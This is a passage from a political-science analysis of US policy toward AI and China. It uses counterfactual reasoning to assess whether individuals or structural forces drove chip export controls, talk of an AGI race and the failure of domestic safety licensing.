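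Fearon's main requirement is "cotenability", a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If changing one thing would also have changed other things that affected the outcome, the imagined case has to include those changes too. He expects small causes, such as a policy decision, to meet this requirement more easily than large ones, such as nationalism. One can imagine 2024 without a particular essay and change nothing else, but imagining away the Chinese threat would also mean changing trade policy, Taiwan and several elections. This creates a bias toward the actions of individuals, because they are the easiest causes to test.

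Individuals should matter most during what political scientists call critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define these as short periods when people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or afterwards. A juncture is specific to a particular institution, so the same months can be critical for one policy and routine for another. It can also end with the earlier arrangements restored.

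For that reason it makes sense to divide the outcome in Washington into four:

- The government treats AI as part of its competition with China.
- Officials name AGI as the prize.
- The government denies China advanced chips.
- Opponents of domestic safety rules resist them in China's name.

### Is China racing to AGI?

The explanation that Washington responded to a threat depends partly on what China wants. China's published plans suggest that it mainly wants to use AI, as Chan (2026) told the Select Committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

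Spending also suggests that China's government doesn't believe the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. When Chan testified in April 2026, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. If China's government held that belief, it would probably close more of the gap, though chip controls limit what Chinese companies could buy with the money.

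China doesn't behave as though it were building a decisive weapon, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that neither the United States nor China has imposed the level of secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, along with detailed technical reports. This makes sense for companies that are a little behind and want customers, but it would be strange for a state to allow it in a race that only one side can win.

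The same evidence also allows a more worried reading. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and Beijing does not need its own plan if a Chinese company builds it and the state then takes control. Officials could also be hiding a programme or change their minds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* itself cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

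Chan compares China's drive to make nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home to the Manhattan Project, though the aim is chips rather than AGI. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get round American controls. Someone who expects AGI could point out that a serious attempt to build it would have to start with chipmaking. But China set a goal in 2014 of leading in all the main areas of chipmaking by 2030, and Chan thinks American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on AI chips, made the drive urgent. The threat that now justifies the controls is therefore partly a response to them.

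The military evidence is stronger and has little to do with AGI. He and Heeks cite Chinese military experts who call AI a focal point of competition between major powers, and describe the army's shift towards "intelligentized warfare". The Cairo Review objects that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. Both accounts can be right, because an army can use a model that a civilian company has published.

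American officials have exaggerated a real rival's strength before. In the 1950s they feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but neither existed. Some critics now underestimate China instead. In 2024, shortly before DeepSeek released R1, an index of government readiness for AI ranked China 23rd in the world (He and Heeks). The index evidently did not measure the ability to build good models.

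On balance, China is a serious competitor in AI and has military ambitions for it. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but there is no good public evidence that the state is racing to build it first. The threat from China can explain why Washington worried about Chinese AI, but it does much less to explain why some officials described AGI as the finish line.

### AI as part of the competition with China

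The idea of an AI arms race took hold early. The phrase "AI cold war" dates from a Wired article of October 2018, according to He and Heeks. The article reported that talk of an arms race over AI had been pervasive in the American media by that summer. Congress had created the National Security Commission on AI that August. Georgetown's centre opened in 2019 and ChatGPT was released in 2022, so neither the centre's staff nor the chatbot can have been necessary for the idea to take hold.

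The institutions were not fully in place either. Congress rewrote export-control law in the same act that created the commission, and the Select Committee came more than four years later. The China-competition coalition formed partly around AI and took up AGI only later. Capoccia and Kelemen would call this a tipping point, in which accumulated pressure eventually produces a change, rather than a critical juncture. Removing any one official would very probably not have changed the outcome. Some version of the Chinese threat was necessary, however, and the outcome would not have come about if China had been bad at AI.

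The best counterfactual for challenging this conclusion is ChatGPT appearing in 2014, before the coalition formed, but it fails Fearon's requirement rather badly. A world that could build ChatGPT in 2014 would have had a different chip industry, and perhaps China would have been different too. Nvidia's leading chip at the start of that year did about 4 trillion operations a second, compared with 312 trillion for the A100. Training GPT-3 in a month would have taken roughly 70,000 of the older chips instead of a thousand.

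Still, there is some evidence of how Washington might have reacted. In 2015 Barack Obama's administration refused to let Intel supply processors for a Chinese supercomputer because it believed the operators were doing work on nuclear weapons, but it did not restrict such chips for all of China. In October 2016 his White House published a report on AI which advised that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. A working chatbot might have changed that advice. As there was no China committee yet, safety officials could have had a few years to set up their own agency, much as Rishi Sunak did in London. This would be more plausible if there were records of Obama's officials discussing advanced AI as a danger to everyone. But Republicans controlled the House throughout 2014 and won the Senate that November, so a licensing law would have been hard to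 pass then too.

### AGI as the prize

The case that particular people mattered is strongest for the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. One paragraph in it is the clearest official statement that the United States should race China to AGI, and Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, said he had proposed it. Without him, the other commissioners might have recommended something else about AI. The commission did so in 2025 and 2026, while he was still a member.

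Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay came out five months before the Commission's report, which suggests but does not prove that the essay influenced it. A commissioner's statement that he took up the idea after reading the essay would help settle the question, while a draft from before June 2024 that already contained the idea would be evidence against any influence.

The ideas in Aschenbrenner's essay were not new, as Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project shows. According to The Cairo Review, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written well before ChatGPT about the decisive advantage that advanced AI might give its owner, though not in the context of competition between great powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a May 2023 Politico article in which Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Without Aschenbrenner, somebody else would probably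 have combined AGI, China and the Manhattan Project, but perhaps later and with fewer readers in Washington.

How far officials accepted the idea is also debatable. Drexel calls "breakaway" dominance the default ambition of many leaders, though often an implicit one. The White House advisers who favoured chip sales did not share that ambition, and the Pentagon left AGI out of its case for more AI funding, even though Congress had given it a committee on the subject. The proposal for a national AGI project depended on a few advocates, and it has mostly faded as they have turned to other subjects.

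### Chips

Some restriction on China's access to chip technology was likely under almost any president. Chan notes that the first Trump administration kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China and stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI recommended more controls on such machines. A rule against selling AI training chips to anyone in China was a much bigger step.

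If Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and their colleagues had never joined Biden's staff, officials worried about missiles and supercomputers could still have wanted a rule. They might have written it around the 64-bit arithmetic that weapons simulations need, which would have made the A100 a less obvious target. They might also have limited it to military buyers, as Obama's officials did. Leaving out this group also slightly weakens the evidence that controls were coming anyway, because some of that evidence comes from the National Security Commission on AI, where Matheny was one of 15 members.

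Internal government drafts from 2021 and 2022 would be the best evidence. If the Pentagon or the Commerce Department had already proposed similar thresholds, the network probably affected only the timing. If the thresholds first appeared in a paper by former Georgetown staff, The Cairo Review's account becomes much more convincing. For now, it seems likely that these officials brought the date forward and turned a military control into one on AI. Without them, China would probably still have faced some limits on the chips it could buy.

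Changes in the threat do not explain what happened next. Chinese models improved quickly in 2025, yet within the year Trump went from banning sales of the H20 to approving sales of the more powerful H200. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reasonably takes such sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The sales also make it harder to call October 2022 a critical juncture. Choices are supposed to matter less after a juncture, but a president's choices still determined how many chips China could buy. The 2022 rule made the licensing system permanent, or nearly so, but did not settle how strict it would be.

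Kamala Harris would probably have made different choices about chip exports than Donald Trump did. Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, notes that people often make a similar claim about the Iraq War, saying the United States would not have started it if Al Gore had been president. Such claims are more believable when the decision was the president's and the losing candidate's record suggested a different choice. Chip licences meet the first condition because the law leaves so much to the executive. As for the second, Harris was vice president when the Biden administration issued all its main chip rules. She would probably have kept some of the officials who wrote them, and it is hard to imagine her allowing H200 sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

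Kamala Harris had no record of doubting the rivalry with China. She represented the United States at the Bletchley Park AI summit, and when she accepted her party's nomination in August 2024 she promised that America, not China, would win the competition for the 21st century. Her victory would therefore probably have meant fewer chips for China. It might also have made AGI more central to policy, since the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights could have taken effect. Industry and allied governments would still have objected to that rule, so she might have softened it. Her transition team's plans for the rule, if they ever become public, would be good evidence of what she would have done.

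### Safety rules at home

A licensing law would very likely have failed even if nobody had mentioned China. American opponents of safety rules had many other advantages. The need for 60 votes in the Senate would probably have been enough by itself to block the law, given how many Republicans disliked regulation of any kind.

It is doubtful that 2023 was a critical juncture for Congress, a time when its choices could have set policy on a different course. Capoccia and Kelemen rightly warn against ignoring near misses, and 2023 looks like one because senators of both parties discussed licences for AI. But many of the people discussing the idea were not in a position to pass it.

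In California, the China argument did not stop legislators from passing a safety bill. To show that the argument decided a case, one would need to find legislators who wanted a rule, had no other objection to it, and dropped it because of China. Among company leaders, Altman's reversal on licensing is the closest example, but his company also stood to gain from lighter rules.

The China argument may matter more to a president who can act alone. In September 2026, while resisting calls to slow down, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two weeks later he signed the accord in which six companies promised to monitor their models, so even he did not treat the race as a reason to reject every precaution. Under Harris, the duty to report large training runs would probably have survived, leaving one binding federal rule in place. She would have needed the same 60 votes for anything stronger.

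### Which predictions held

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's advocacy coalition framework fits these events best. The Commission stopped asking for an AGI project but kept recommending restrictions on China, almost exactly as the framework implies. Even Scott Bessent, the most likely exception, did not give up chip restrictions when he began to speak about shared dangers.

Kingdon's prediction also held, though the test was not very demanding. Chip controls dating from before ChatGPT expanded, while the licensing schemes of 2023 failed. But chip controls also had richer supporters and fewer American opponents, so their age may not have made the difference. The Pentagon's committee on AGI was a new idea that became law, but it had no budget and no obvious older competitor.

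The theory of bureaucratic politics fits the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, but not the Pentagon's budget request or Matheny's steady interest in catastrophic risk. Krasner's objection that presidents matter more than agencies seems stronger after two years of Trump's decisions on chips.

Securitization theory fits Chinese technology in general better than AGI, because the chip controls came before most lawmakers had an opinion on AGI.

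The image of advanced AI changed, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, but contrary to their theory, the work did not move to different committees. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on winning the AI race and kept its jurisdiction. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking handled the chip bills because they already had authority over exports.

Jacobson and colleagues' idea of subsystem shopping fits Mitt Romney's group and OpenAI, both of which presented their requests to Congress as part of the competition with China. The idea also predicts that sponsors will leave China policy if it becomes partisan, which remains untested because both parties still support chip controls. A select committee on AI, which Hakeem Jeffries has not ruled out, would allow a related test by giving sponsors of AGI bills an alternative while China policy was still popular. Their choice would show how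 much they had valued the China label.
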